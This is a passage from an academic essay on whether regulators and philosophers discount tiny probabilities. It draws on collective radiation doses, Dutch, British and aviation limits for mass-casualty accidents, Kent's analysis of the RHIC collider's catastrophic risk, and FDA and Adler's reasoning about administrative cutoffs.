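The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* uses a hypothetical example to show that a limit on individual risk ignores how many people are exposed. If each of 1,000 people runs a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, the expected deaths are 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If the whole American population of 230 million runs the same risk, the expected deaths are 230 a year. An official who looks only at individual risk will respond to both situations in much the same way, though it is plainly worth more effort to save 230 lives than a thousandth of one. The same book includes the National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives*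 (1986), which nevertheless recommends a well-designed de minimis policy as a way to ignore trivial risks without giving up on safety.

The two situations also differ in what is likely to happen. Among the 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies in a given year is about 0.1%, so an official who does nothing will probably see no deaths in her career. Among 230 million people with independent risks, the chance that nobody dies in a given year is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and the chance of fewer than 180 deaths is below one in a thousand. If she tolerates this risk, she accepts roughly 230 deaths a year, a number she can predict quite accurately without knowing who will die. She may be right to accept them, because prevention may cost too much or the product may do a lot of good, but she can't defend her choice by saying that deaths are improbable.

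The loss is near-certain only if people's risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose toxicologists think there is a 99% chance that an additive is harmless and a 1% chance that it kills 1 in 10,000 consumers a year. Each consumer's risk is again one in a million and the expected deaths are again 230, but now the most likely result is that nobody dies, and there is a 1% chance of 23,000 deaths. An official who approves this additive is gambling, but the 1% chance is not tiny. It is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and Monton would certainly count it. Agencies usually calculate an upper limit rather than average over such doubts. They assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose even when the dose is low. FDA's estimate of 1,200 cancer deaths a year from the sweetener saccharin was a limit of this kind, and the agency said that the true number was between zero and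 1,200.

### Adding up small doses of radiation

National radiation authorities exempt some ordinary products that contain a little radioactive material from control. One traditional criterion for exemption is that a source gives each person only a small dose and that the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, is also small. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, the collective dose is a measure of expected cancers. Smoke detectors show why regulators would look at both. One detector adds almost nothing to either figure. All the detectors in a country together still give each person a small dose, but the collective dose may be substantial.

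The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standards many countries copy into their own law, sets the individual criterion at 10 microsieverts a year. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the harm to the body.) Sadowitz and Graham report a Nuclear Regulatory Commission conversion under which this dose carries an annual cancer risk of about 1 in 2 million. A practice that gave this dose to 1,000 people would cause 0.0005 expected cancers a year, from a collective dose of 0.01 sieverts. One that gave it to 230 million people would cause 115, from a collective dose of 2,300 sieverts.

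For unlikely situations, such as an accident with an exempt source, the IAEA allows up to 1 millisievert a year, a hundred times its usual limit. So regulators accept a larger dose when it is less likely, as someone who multiplied doses by probabilities would. But they still cap the dose, whereas an official who discounted small probabilities would stop considering its size once the accident was unlikely enough.

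The current international wording puts less emphasis on totals. In its 2023 guide to exemption, the IAEA says that a regulator may exempt a source because the exposure and potential exposure are "too small to warrant" control, or because exemption is the best option for protection whatever the doses are. This definition doesn't mention collective dose, so the older pairing is better evidence of how radiation regulators have reasoned than of what they must do now. The second ground in the new definition also doesn't support discounting, since a regulator can use it even when the risk is not small.

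The public has not always accepted a cutoff for individual doses. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed treating some exposures as "below regulatory concern". For closed nuclear sites it suggested a limit of 100 microsieverts a year, which it equated with an annual cancer risk of about 5 in a million. The public objected, and the commission never adopted the limit.

### Running the same small risk many times

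One person who runs a risk on many occasions is in much the same position as many people who each run it once. If an event has probability p on each occasion and the occasions are independent, the chance of escaping it once is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n independent occasions carries a probability p of harm, the chance of suffering the harm at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is well below 1. With p at one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% over a thousand occasions, 9.5% over a hundred thousand, 63% over a million and more than 99% over five million. A person who ignores the risk each time because it is only one in a million will almost certainly suffer the harm over enough occasions.

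Philosophers have argued against ignoring tiny chances by pointing to cases that involve many people or many occasions. Derek Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981) replied to two essays arguing that a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances and so would have no reason to vote. On one estimate, a vote in an American presidential election had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. Since there were 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit an American would get from that candidate's victory, so voting was worthwhile if that average was more than half the burden of going to the polls. Parfit allowed that there may be no sense in worrying about a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. But he thought a nuclear engineer would be quite rational to think about the same chance of killing a million people, and that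 anyone who disagreed needed to show why.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, extends the example of the engineers. Suppose they ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many reactors, the engineers would soon have run the risk a million times. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 9.5% on the first day and would pass 50% within a week, which would make that way of building reactors indefensible.

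This is a powerful objection to those engineers' rule, but a defender of discounting can reject the rule too. She can say that the engineers should first work out the chance that *any* component causes a catastrophe, and only then ask whether it is small enough to ignore, which it obviously isn't. Parfit distinguishes the claim that we should not ignore a small chance when we will take it very many times from the claim that we should not ignore any chance, however small, when the stakes are very high. The arithmetic about the components supports the first claim, which both sides can accept. For the second, which is the disputed one, he relies on most people's intuition about an engineer who faces a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

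### The dispute over seat belts

The same difficulty arises with helmets and seat belts. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks wearing a helmet or a seat belt is fanatical. They conclude that acting on probabilities of that size to improve the very long-term future is not fanatical either.

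The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* offers two replies. The first is that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so a driver who buckles up is more like someone picking up a free lottery ticket than like a fanatic, who gives up a great deal for a tiny chance. This seems right, but it limits the example more than it refutes it, because someone who really counted a one-in-a-million chance of death as zero would have no reason to accept even a small inconvenience to reduce it.

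The second reply is that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how a journey is divided. A 500-mile journey can be counted as 500 one-mile journeys, each with a risk of about 1 in 500 million. A driver who ignored risks of that size would never wear a belt if she considered each mile separately, but would wear one if she considered the miles as a single trip. The essay's answer is that she should consider all her driving together and treat wearing a belt on any one trip as part of a general policy. Its estimate of a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which no sensible threshold would exclude.

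The essay's figures are somewhat inconsistent. At one in a million per 500 miles, a driver would have to drive about five million miles to reach a 1 in 100 chance of death. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years would have a lifetime risk of about 1 in 800, and a seat belt would prevent only some of those deaths. But even 1 in 800 is more than a thousand times as high as one in a million, so the reply still holds. Seat belts are poor evidence that people give weight to tiny probabilities, because most drivers can see the belt as protection against a risk that isn't tiny.

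A reader commenting on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that one person deciding whether to wear a seat belt should consider her total risk over many trips, but doubts that this extends to groups. If a driver talks herself out of wearing the belt today, she can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so her choice today affects the total risk she will run. She has much less influence over what everyone else does. So when one person's contribution to a large group effort has a negligible chance of mattering, it is unclear whether she should take into account the chance that the whole effort succeeds. Kosonen's case of many people who can each do very little to stop an asteroid raises the same question.

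### Chances that do not add up

Many official cutoffs are no precedent for discounting tiny probabilities because they apply to large numbers of people or occasions. But this doesn't show that a person must give weight to a tiny probability that she will face only once. In Martin Smith's example, a pedestrian faces a mugger who has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to start a nuclear war. Even if the pedestrian met a thousand such muggers in his life and their threats were independent, the chance that any of them could carry out the threat would be about one in a million. The total risk of this kind over his lifetime would still be tiny, so he can consider all of it together and still keep his wallet every time.

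Even if the pedestrian should consider everyone's encounters and not just his own, the formula for repeated risks greatly exaggerates the total chance of war, because it assumes that the encounters are independent. By that formula, if eight billion people each met a stranger with a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a war, and all of them kept their wallets, war would be almost certain. But the one-in-a-billion figure mostly reflects doubt about whether strangers in the street can order nuclear strikes at all, and that doubt is the same in every encounter. If they can't, none of the eight billion strangers could start a war that way.

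People also have less reason to rely on expected deaths when they face a choice only once. For a food additive that 230 million people eat, the expected number of deaths is a good forecast of the actual number, and an official who ignores it will overlook about 230 deaths a year. If the pedestrian keeps his wallet, almost certainly nobody will die, but five billion people will if the threat is real, so the expected number of five is not a good forecast. An expected utility theorist may still be right that he should act as though five lives were at stake, but she needs an argument about single choices to show it, such as the one from the devil's 50,000 bargains.

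## Stricter limits for accidents that kill many people

Each case of cancer harms one person, so the American decisions about carcinogens don't show whether regulators' cutoffs depend on how much is at stake. Rules for accidents that could kill many people at once provide a direct test. Dutch and British regulators have published limits for such accidents, and aviation regulators have limits for dangerous failures.

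### Plotting frequency against deaths

A societal risk limit caps the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. To check whether a chemical plant meets such a limit, engineers list its possible accidents and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number N, they add up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill N or more people. A graph of these totals against N is called an F-N curve. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. The limit is a second line on the graph, and the plant meets it if its curve stays below that line.

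One can write the limit as

p*(N) = c / N^a

Here p*(N) is the highest acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills N or more people, c is the limit for a single death, and the exponent a determines how fast the limit falls as N grows.

If a = 0, the limit is the same for one death as for a billion. Someone who ignored outcomes below such a limit would be discounting small probabilities. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Then p*(N) · N = c, so an accident of any given size may cause at most c expected deaths a year. If a = 2, the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer, so the limit allows fewer expected deaths from larger accidents. An official who adopts this limit treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

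An exponent between 0 and 1 gives some weight to numbers, but less than a calculation of expected deaths would. If N is the number of people exposed, the American decisions that Travis and colleagues reviewed correspond to an exponent slightly below one half.

### Dutch, British and aviation limits

The Dutch decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) sets limits for industrial sites to protect people nearby. Accidents that kill ten or more people should have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, those that kill 100 or more at most 1 in 10 million, and those that kill 1,000 or more at most 1 in a billion. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the limit a hundredfold, so a is 2 and c is 1 in 1,000. A later decree on the transport of dangerous substances (Staatsblad, 2013) lowers the limit at the same rate but permits ten times the probability for each number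 of deaths.

The 2004 decree also set an individual limit of one in a million a year for places such as homes, schools and hospitals. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and a single explosion, with a probability of 1 in 2 million a year, would kill them all. Each resident's risk is half the individual limit, but the chance of 1,000 deaths is 500 times the societal limit. Dutch officials who checked only the individual limit would have missed the risk of many people dying at once, which the societal limit was meant to address.

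Officials had to observe the individual limit. For the societal limit, they only had to report in the reasons for their decision how the plant compared with it, and they could approve a plant that exceeded it. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, by the Dutch public-safety institute NIPV, describes the societal limit as an orienting value rather than a hard norm.

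The Dutch government later changed its approach. Since January 2024, officials have considered the risk to groups within "attention areas" around a hazard, according to the notes to a 2026 draft decree from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, the *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*. For most plants, the edge of such an area depends on how far dangerous heat, blast or toxic gas would reach. The ministry found the old curve abstract and the calculation behind it complex. It also wanted officials to consider measures that the calculation ignored, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the plant. The individual limit of one in a million a year remains. The steep Dutch line therefore no longer reflects what regulators require, but it is evidence of how they once reasoned about large accidents.

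In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from an inquiry into the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that its criteria are guidelines, and that this one may not suit different dangers such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE's web page *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in July 2024, still presents the document as the approach its inspectors take.

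A single point doesn't determine a slope. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its instructions to inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE drew a line through the point with a = 1, which makes c equal to 0.01 expected deaths a year. It preferred to measure expected deaths because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. HSE has withdrawn these instructions, and even while they applied, its policy was not to enforce improvements solely because many people might die together.

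A plant can be well over the Dutch limits and well under the British one. Suppose the only two possible accidents at a plant are one that would kill 20 people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and one that would kill 200, with a probability of 1 in a million a year. The plant's risk is about ten times the Dutch limit at both 10 and 100 deaths. But its chance of killing 50 or more people is 1/200 of the British limit.

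Aviation regulators grade failures from minor to catastrophic and require worse failures to be rarer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the limit for the most serious failures from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document: the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure exactly at this limit would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

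| Rule | Limit | Exponent a | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch decree of 2004, industrial sites | 10 or more deaths: 1 in 100,000 a year; 100 or more: 1 in 10 million; 1,000 or more: 1 in a billion | 2 | Point of comparison until 2024 |
| Dutch decree of 2013, transport | Ten times the probability at each point | 2 | Point of comparison until 2024 |
| HSE, major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths: 1 in 5,000 a year | Not fixed by one point; 1 in withdrawn instructions | Guideline in use |
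| FAA, catastrophic failures | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No number of deaths in the limit | Figure from 1988 |

Koessler and her co-authors reviewed thresholds in other industries before discussing limits for AI, and they report that thresholds with several pairs of probability and severity seem much more common than those with one. The Dutch rules fit that pattern. But a defender of discounting could point out that each of these limits stops getting stricter once the number of deaths is high enough. Under the FAA's wording, the same limit applies to a failure that would bring down an airliner with 400 people aboard as to one that would bring down an aircraft with 40. Read literally, the Dutch limit stops falling at 1,000 deaths and the British one at 50, since both apply to that number "or more".

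However, the flat stretches are weak support for discounting. An aircraft or a chemical plant can kill only a limited number of people, so the officials who wrote these rules had little reason to say what should happen at a million deaths. More important, the limits restrict what officials should permit, but don't allow them to ignore accidents that fall below the limits. Under the 2004 decree, Dutch authorities had to describe how they could reduce the risk to groups, prepare for a disaster and help people to safety, even if a plant was well below the line. To compare a plant with the line, they had to estimate the chance of 1,000 deaths down to one in a billion a year, a thousand times below the figure that regulators supposedly treat as zero.

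HSE uses one in a million a year as something like a lower cutoff and calls an individual risk of death below that level "broadly acceptable", whereas Dutch officials treat the same number as the most they may permit. But British inspectors can't automatically ignore risks below the cutoff. In the late 1990s the average Briton's risk of dying in a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, and HSE still took enforcement action because landlords were endangering tenants by skipping simple safety checks. HSE also allows inspectors to treat a hazard as insignificant only if the risk is negligible and the hazard raises no wider concern in society. The prospect of many deaths at once usually does raise such concern.

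### Why a falling limit does not stop the mugger

Suppose a pedestrian borrowed one of these lines to decide which threats to ignore. He would disregard a threat to kill N people if he thought its probability was below c/N^a. If he gives the mugger a probability p of being able and willing to carry out the threat, the mugger needs to threaten more than

N = (c/p)^(1/a)

people. With p at one in a billion and the extended British line, this number is 10 million. With the Dutch line it is only 1,000. A steeper limit makes the pedestrian easier to rob, because it demands more concern about large accidents than expected deaths would. With a = 0 the formula has no solution, since raising N doesn't lower the threshold. Only a flat line protects him from every such threat, and regulators didn't draw one.

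The threat from Martin Smith's mugger is far beyond either number. If the encounter counts as a year's worth of risk, the British limit for five billion deaths would be 1 in 500 billion, and the threat's probability of one in a billion is 500 times that limit.

The pedestrian could still have other reasons to refuse the mugger. As the threats grow, the pedestrian's credence in them might fall faster than the limit does. Also, only about eight billion people are alive. At that number of deaths the British line reaches about 1 in 800 billion, so someone who thought the mugger less credible than that could ignore any threat to the present population. The mugger would then have to appeal to future generations or to the happy days in the Seventh Dimension. But both reasons depend on a claim about the evidence or about how many lives are at stake, which the regulators' limit doesn't supply.

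### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Limits for chemical plants cover accidents that kill at most a few thousand people. In the late 1990s, physicists had to consider far more deaths. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, and newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the planet.

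The scenario physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. For a disaster to happen, this matter would have to be stable and form negatively charged lumps, and the collider would have to produce one. The lump would then have to survive long enough to slow down and start absorbing ordinary nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three steps convincing.

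Two groups also looked for evidence of safety that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If these often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have survived and astronomers would see more stars exploding. Arnon Dar and two colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the probability of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Wit Busza and three colleagues used the Moon's survival. Their revised paper gave bounds from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

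These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to the claim that the bounds alone showed the collider to be safe, though he did not claim that it was dangerous. He proposed asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were known to equal the bound. If not, the case for safety has to rest on something else, such as the theoretical arguments.

With about six billion people alive, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Under Busza's weakest bound, expected deaths could be as high as 60,000. Kent thought the American government clearly would not have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He then appealed to two standard principles of risk analysis: that people are normally averse to risk, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together they imply that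 a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

This argument doesn't refute discounting, because its principles already rule discounting out. Someone who treats a probability of 2 in 100 million as zero denies that the gamble is as bad as 120 certain deaths, even if he is sure those deaths would be unacceptable. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, seems to have been at least tempted by that view. Kent quotes him as calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

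In this case, experts apparently did dismiss a tiny probability of the worst possible outcome, but their example is weak evidence that doing so is rational. Busza's group first described bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group inferred from their main bound that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but at that bound, a run that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent criticized them, Busza and his colleagues removed their reassuring descriptions and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They still thought the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves, but that is a claim about how likely the catastrophe was and doesn't require anyone to ignore small probabilities.

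An earlier case involved a limit closer to the regulators' one in a million. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an account of her interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

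Kent could not find any calculation that gives such a number. The Los Alamos report gives physical reasons why the fire could not spread and estimates no probability, though it leaves open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and that he regarded a real risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would have been about 7,000 expected deaths. Even on this reading, Compton did not treat the probability as zero, since he was prepared to give up the bomb, in wartime, if the risk exceeded his limit.

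### From a radiation limit to the whole population

Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with how regulators treat ordinary hazards. He started from a 1992 policy of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, and set a separate limit of one in a million a year for unlikely natural events that could cause such harm. These limits protected the most exposed people, typically a group of a few to a few hundred. Kent assumed that a typical event would kill about five people.

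The policy therefore treats a probability of more than one in a million a year of killing five people as unacceptable. If an event that kills six billion has to be rarer in proportion, its limit is

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year

Kent rounds this to 1 in 10¹⁵, or one in a million billion. He argues that an acceptable probability would have to be far below that, because he thinks people should be averse to risk.

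This counts only people now alive. If humanity survived for the billion years the Earth has left, with a steady population of 10¹⁰ and lifespans of 100 years, about 10¹⁷ people would live in that time. That is about 10⁷ times the present population, so counting them would make a catastrophe's death toll 10⁷ times larger and lower the limit to 1 in 10²² a year. Kent calls this calculation crude and accepts that counting future lives is controversial. For instance, it is unclear who suffers a loss if future people never exist.

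In the formula, his line has a = 1 and c = 5 in a million. The slope comes from his principles rather than from the radiation board, whose limits concern the risk to each individual and don't fall as the group gets bigger. He could also have chosen a different starting point. If he had started with a group of 300 instead of five, his first limit would have been 60 times looser. If he had started from HSE's criterion for industrial accidents, the limit would have been about 1 in 600 billion a year, which is 2,000 times looser. Regulators' practice therefore doesn't lead specifically to 1 in 10¹⁵. But even 1 in 600 billion is more than 1,000 times stricter than Dar's bound, which comes to 1 in 500 million for each year of operation.

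### Objections to such strict limits

Kent partly accepts the objection that the calculation leaves out the experiment's benefits. Including them wouldn't change his comparison with 120 certain deaths, since he assumes that the government would have rejected those even after considering what RHIC might discover. But it does affect the limit of 1 in 10¹⁵. The research might have some small chance, perhaps well above 1 in 10¹⁵, of leading to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and this could outweigh an even smaller chance of disaster. The research could also cause unforeseen harms. Weighing these possibilities might show that the risk is worth taking but, as Kent says, couldn't show that it is negligible. It also wouldn't support the discounter's view, because weighing one tiny probability against another means counting both.

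Another objection is that if every activity needed proof that its chance of ending the world was below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, much besides physics might have to stop. Kent replies that operators already meet limits of one in a million, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC. He would reconsider a strict policy that proved unworkable, but he wants to see actual examples first.

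His reply underrates how hard it is to show that a catastrophe has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵. Such a proof is only as reliable as the theory and the people behind it, and few arguments in physics deserve that much confidence. Kent himself says that the empirical bounds depend on assumptions, and that one cannot infer very small risks without great confidence in those assumptions. It may therefore be impossible to verify that even a harmless experiment meets so low a limit. This is a serious practical objection to the limit, but someone who can't establish that a risk is small has no reason to treat it as zero.

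People also value things other than survival. Many enjoy risky pleasures, and perhaps humanity as a whole would live worse if it worried about remote dangers. Kent finds this arguable, but points out that public policy counts lives because people agree more about the value of lives than about the value of most other things. One might add that climbers choose the danger they face, whereas a collider that destroyed the Earth would kill people who had never heard of it.

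Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven favoured a comparison with natural risks. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might kill everyone. Since some people might survive, the risk of extinction from such an impact is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. A more cautious version requires the risk to be far below that.

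This test would give the discounter a threshold for extinction. Yet Kent does not see why the existence of one danger should justify imposing another. Everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumber the deaths it causes. People are also working on ways to deflect asteroids, so impacts are not entirely unavoidable. The test would not have settled the dispute over RHIC either, because Dar's main bound, 2 in a billion a year, is slightly too weak to show that the collider passes even the less cautious version. Kent doesn't dismiss the test entirely, because many thoughtful people find it reasonable, but he denies that there was enough agreement on it to justify imposing a risk of extinction.

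### Where the analysis of catastrophes stops

The best reply for those who defend ignoring tiny probabilities is that everyone stops analyzing risks at some point. Engineers don't trace every chain of events to its end, and physicists don't commission a study of each new way an experiment might conceivably destroy the world. If even people who analyze catastrophes ignore sufficiently improbable ones, the defenders can argue, then they accept a threshold in practice, and the only disagreement is over where to set it.

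In its now-withdrawn instructions for chemical sites, HSE assumed that the boundary of "broadly acceptable" societal risk lay a hundred times below the tolerable limit. That puts the boundary at about 1 in 500,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. If a rough calculation showed that a site was below the boundary, and the operator followed good practice, inspectors might ask for no further analysis.

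So the analysis did stop while some probability of mass death remained. But the boundary ran parallel to the upper limit. It was 1 in 10 million a year for an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and extending the line to eight billion deaths would give about 1 in 80 trillion, only about ten times looser than Kent's 1 in 10¹⁵. Expected deaths are 1 in 10,000 a year at every point on the line. Inspectors who used it were disregarding accidents that were improbable *for their size*, which a believer in expected utility can also do when further study would cost more than it could save. HSE also told them that operators below the boundary should at least consider obvious and cheap precautions, which would make no sense if the remaining risk didn't matter at all.

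## Administrative reasons for having cutoffs

When agencies explain their cutoffs, they mostly give practical reasons, such as saving staff time and keeping decisions consistent.

### What agencies say cutoffs are for

Chemicals can pass into food from packaging or processing machines. American law treats these chemicals as food additives, so a manufacturer normally has to petition the FDA and wait for an extensive safety review. FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) created a shorter route by exempting a chemical that would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, as long as nobody has shown that it causes cancer. Under eCFR's *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* (1995), manufacturers need no petition for an exempted use.

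The FDA based its limit of 0.5 parts per billion on a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk. Its staff compared the potency of 477 known carcinogens and found that most would add less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of someone who ate them at that level every day. So if an exempted chemical later turned out to cause cancer, the added risk would probably be below one in a million. The agency had earlier considered a limit ten times lower, which would have given an 85% chance of staying below that risk, but it chose 0.5 as a compromise between caution and practicality.

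The FDA wrote that its exemption process was meant "to minimize the use of agency and industry resources" on substances of negligible concern. It also wanted consistent decisions, so it had a small team of its own staff decide every case. Otherwise, similar cases could be judged differently. For example, when a test finds none of a chemical in food, the food may still contain any amount below the detection limit, and experts disagree about whether to assume the full limit or half of it. The exemptions bind the agency, so manufacturers can sell exempted products without fear of enforcement.

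A person who thinks every probability counts could accept all of these reasons. Other parts of the rule are hard to reconcile with the view that a risk below one in a million counts for nothing. FDA worried that several exempted uses of one chemical, each trivial, could together significantly increase how much of it people eat. It also refused to exempt known carcinogens at any level, because the statute deems them unsafe however low the risk. A chemical known to carry a risk of one in a billion therefore can't qualify for the exemption, even though an untested chemical that might carry a risk of nearly one in a million can.

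In 1986 the National Academy of Engineering gave another motive for cutoffs. Some safety laws didn't allow officials to consider cost, at least in principle. Under such a law, an official couldn't leave a risk alone because it was too expensive to remove, but could still call it too small to count. The academy thought a de minimis policy could avoid "risk-cost trade-offs that many find offensive and certain laws prohibit". If so, an agency may call a risk negligible partly because it can't admit to having weighed the risk against the cost of removing it.

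### Whether an ideal official would want a cutoff

Adler asks whether an official would have any use for a cutoff if she had no practical limitations. His ideal official doesn't know what will happen, but she has a probability for every possible outcome, calculates instantly and without using any resources, and always does what morality requires. He considers several moral theories and finds no good reason for her to use a cutoff under any of them, though he leaves some versions of social contract theory undecided.

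Suppose first that morality requires her to promote people's welfare. She ranks every possible history of the world by how well people's lives go and picks the policy with the highest expected social welfare. As an outcome becomes less probable, its weight in the sum shrinks in proportion and never suddenly drops to zero. A rule that ignored improbable outcomes might nearly always recommend the same policies, but it would sometimes recommend a worse one, and an official who needs no time or effort to calculate gains nothing by using it. The same argument applies if she must promote health instead of welfare.

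Moral rights look more promising as a defense of cutoffs, because it is plausible that you don't wrong someone by exposing her to a minute risk. Adler replies with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it kills you, he has surely wronged you. Driving to work may also kill someone, but the benefit of driving excuses the driver, and the man with the bomb has no such excuse.

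Some rights theorists hold that merely imposing a risk wrongs people unless the benefits exceed the expected harm by some multiple. Adler imagines a polluting process that causes 10 expected deaths a year, exposes some people to a risk of 1 in 10,000 and saves $70 million. If a life is worth $6 million, the benefits are only 7/6 of the harm, and these theorists will demand more. If the risks were a hundred times lower and the savings the same, the ratio would be about 117, which might be enough. But if the savings were also a hundred times lower, the ratio would again be 7/6 and the process would still be wrong, even though nobody's risk would exceed one in a million.

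Adler also considers theories that derive morality from a hypothetical contract. The philosopher John Rawls thought the parties to such a contract would choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. This rule is even further from discounting tiny probabilities than expected utility theory is, because a terrible outcome can determine the choice however improbable it is.

### Does the argument beg the question?

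Adler takes expected utility theory as the best account of how to choose under uncertainty, and says that no real competitor had emerged among people who judge actions by their consequences. Discounters, who think it is rational to ignore tiny probabilities, believe they have one. The arguments about welfare and health beg the question against them, because those arguments start from a formula that has no threshold.

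The arguments about rights are less circular, because the judgment about the man with the bomb doesn't depend on expected utility. But Monton could accept that judgment too, since 1 in 10 million is far above his threshold. The judgment also concerns what we should say after the bomb has exploded, whereas discounting is a rule for choosing beforehand.

Adler's claim about competitors is also out of date. Martin Smith has since proposed his own theory, which he defends against critics in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. But its threshold is not a probability, so even if the theory is correct, it doesn't justify a one-in-a-million cutoff.

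The circularity would be a serious problem for an argument against discounting, but it matters much less for interpreting what regulators do. Adler's explanation, that cutoffs reduce the work of making decisions, fits the FDA's stated reasons better than the discounter's explanation does, and it could be correct even if expected utility theory is false.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose an agency faces 1,000 minor hazards. A full analysis of one hazard costs $200,000, and a quick check of whether anyone's risk exceeds a cutoff costs $5,000. The check clears 950 hazards and leaves 50 for full analysis. Each of the 950 causes 0.01 expected deaths. To favor full analysis as much as possible, assume that it would always reveal a free way to prevent those deaths, and value each life at $6 million.

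| | Analyze everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | None | $5 million |
| Full analyses | $200 million | $10 million |
| Deaths that analysis would have prevented | None | 9.5, valued at $57 million |
| Total cost | $200 million | $72 million |

Screening is better by $128 million, even though the agency gives full weight to every death. It remains better as long as the hazards it clears cause fewer than about 31 expected deaths in total.

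An agency using the one-in-a-million cutoff would also clear a hazard with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive, because each person's risk is a thousand times below the cutoff. Preventing the eight expected deaths would be worth $48 million, but the agency would ignore them to save less than $200,000. Even if a full analysis had only a 1 in 100 chance of finding a remedy, it would be worth $480,000, more than twice its cost. If the probability of the catastrophe were above about 1 in 375 million, skipping this one analysis could cost more than the agency gained by screening the other thousand hazards.

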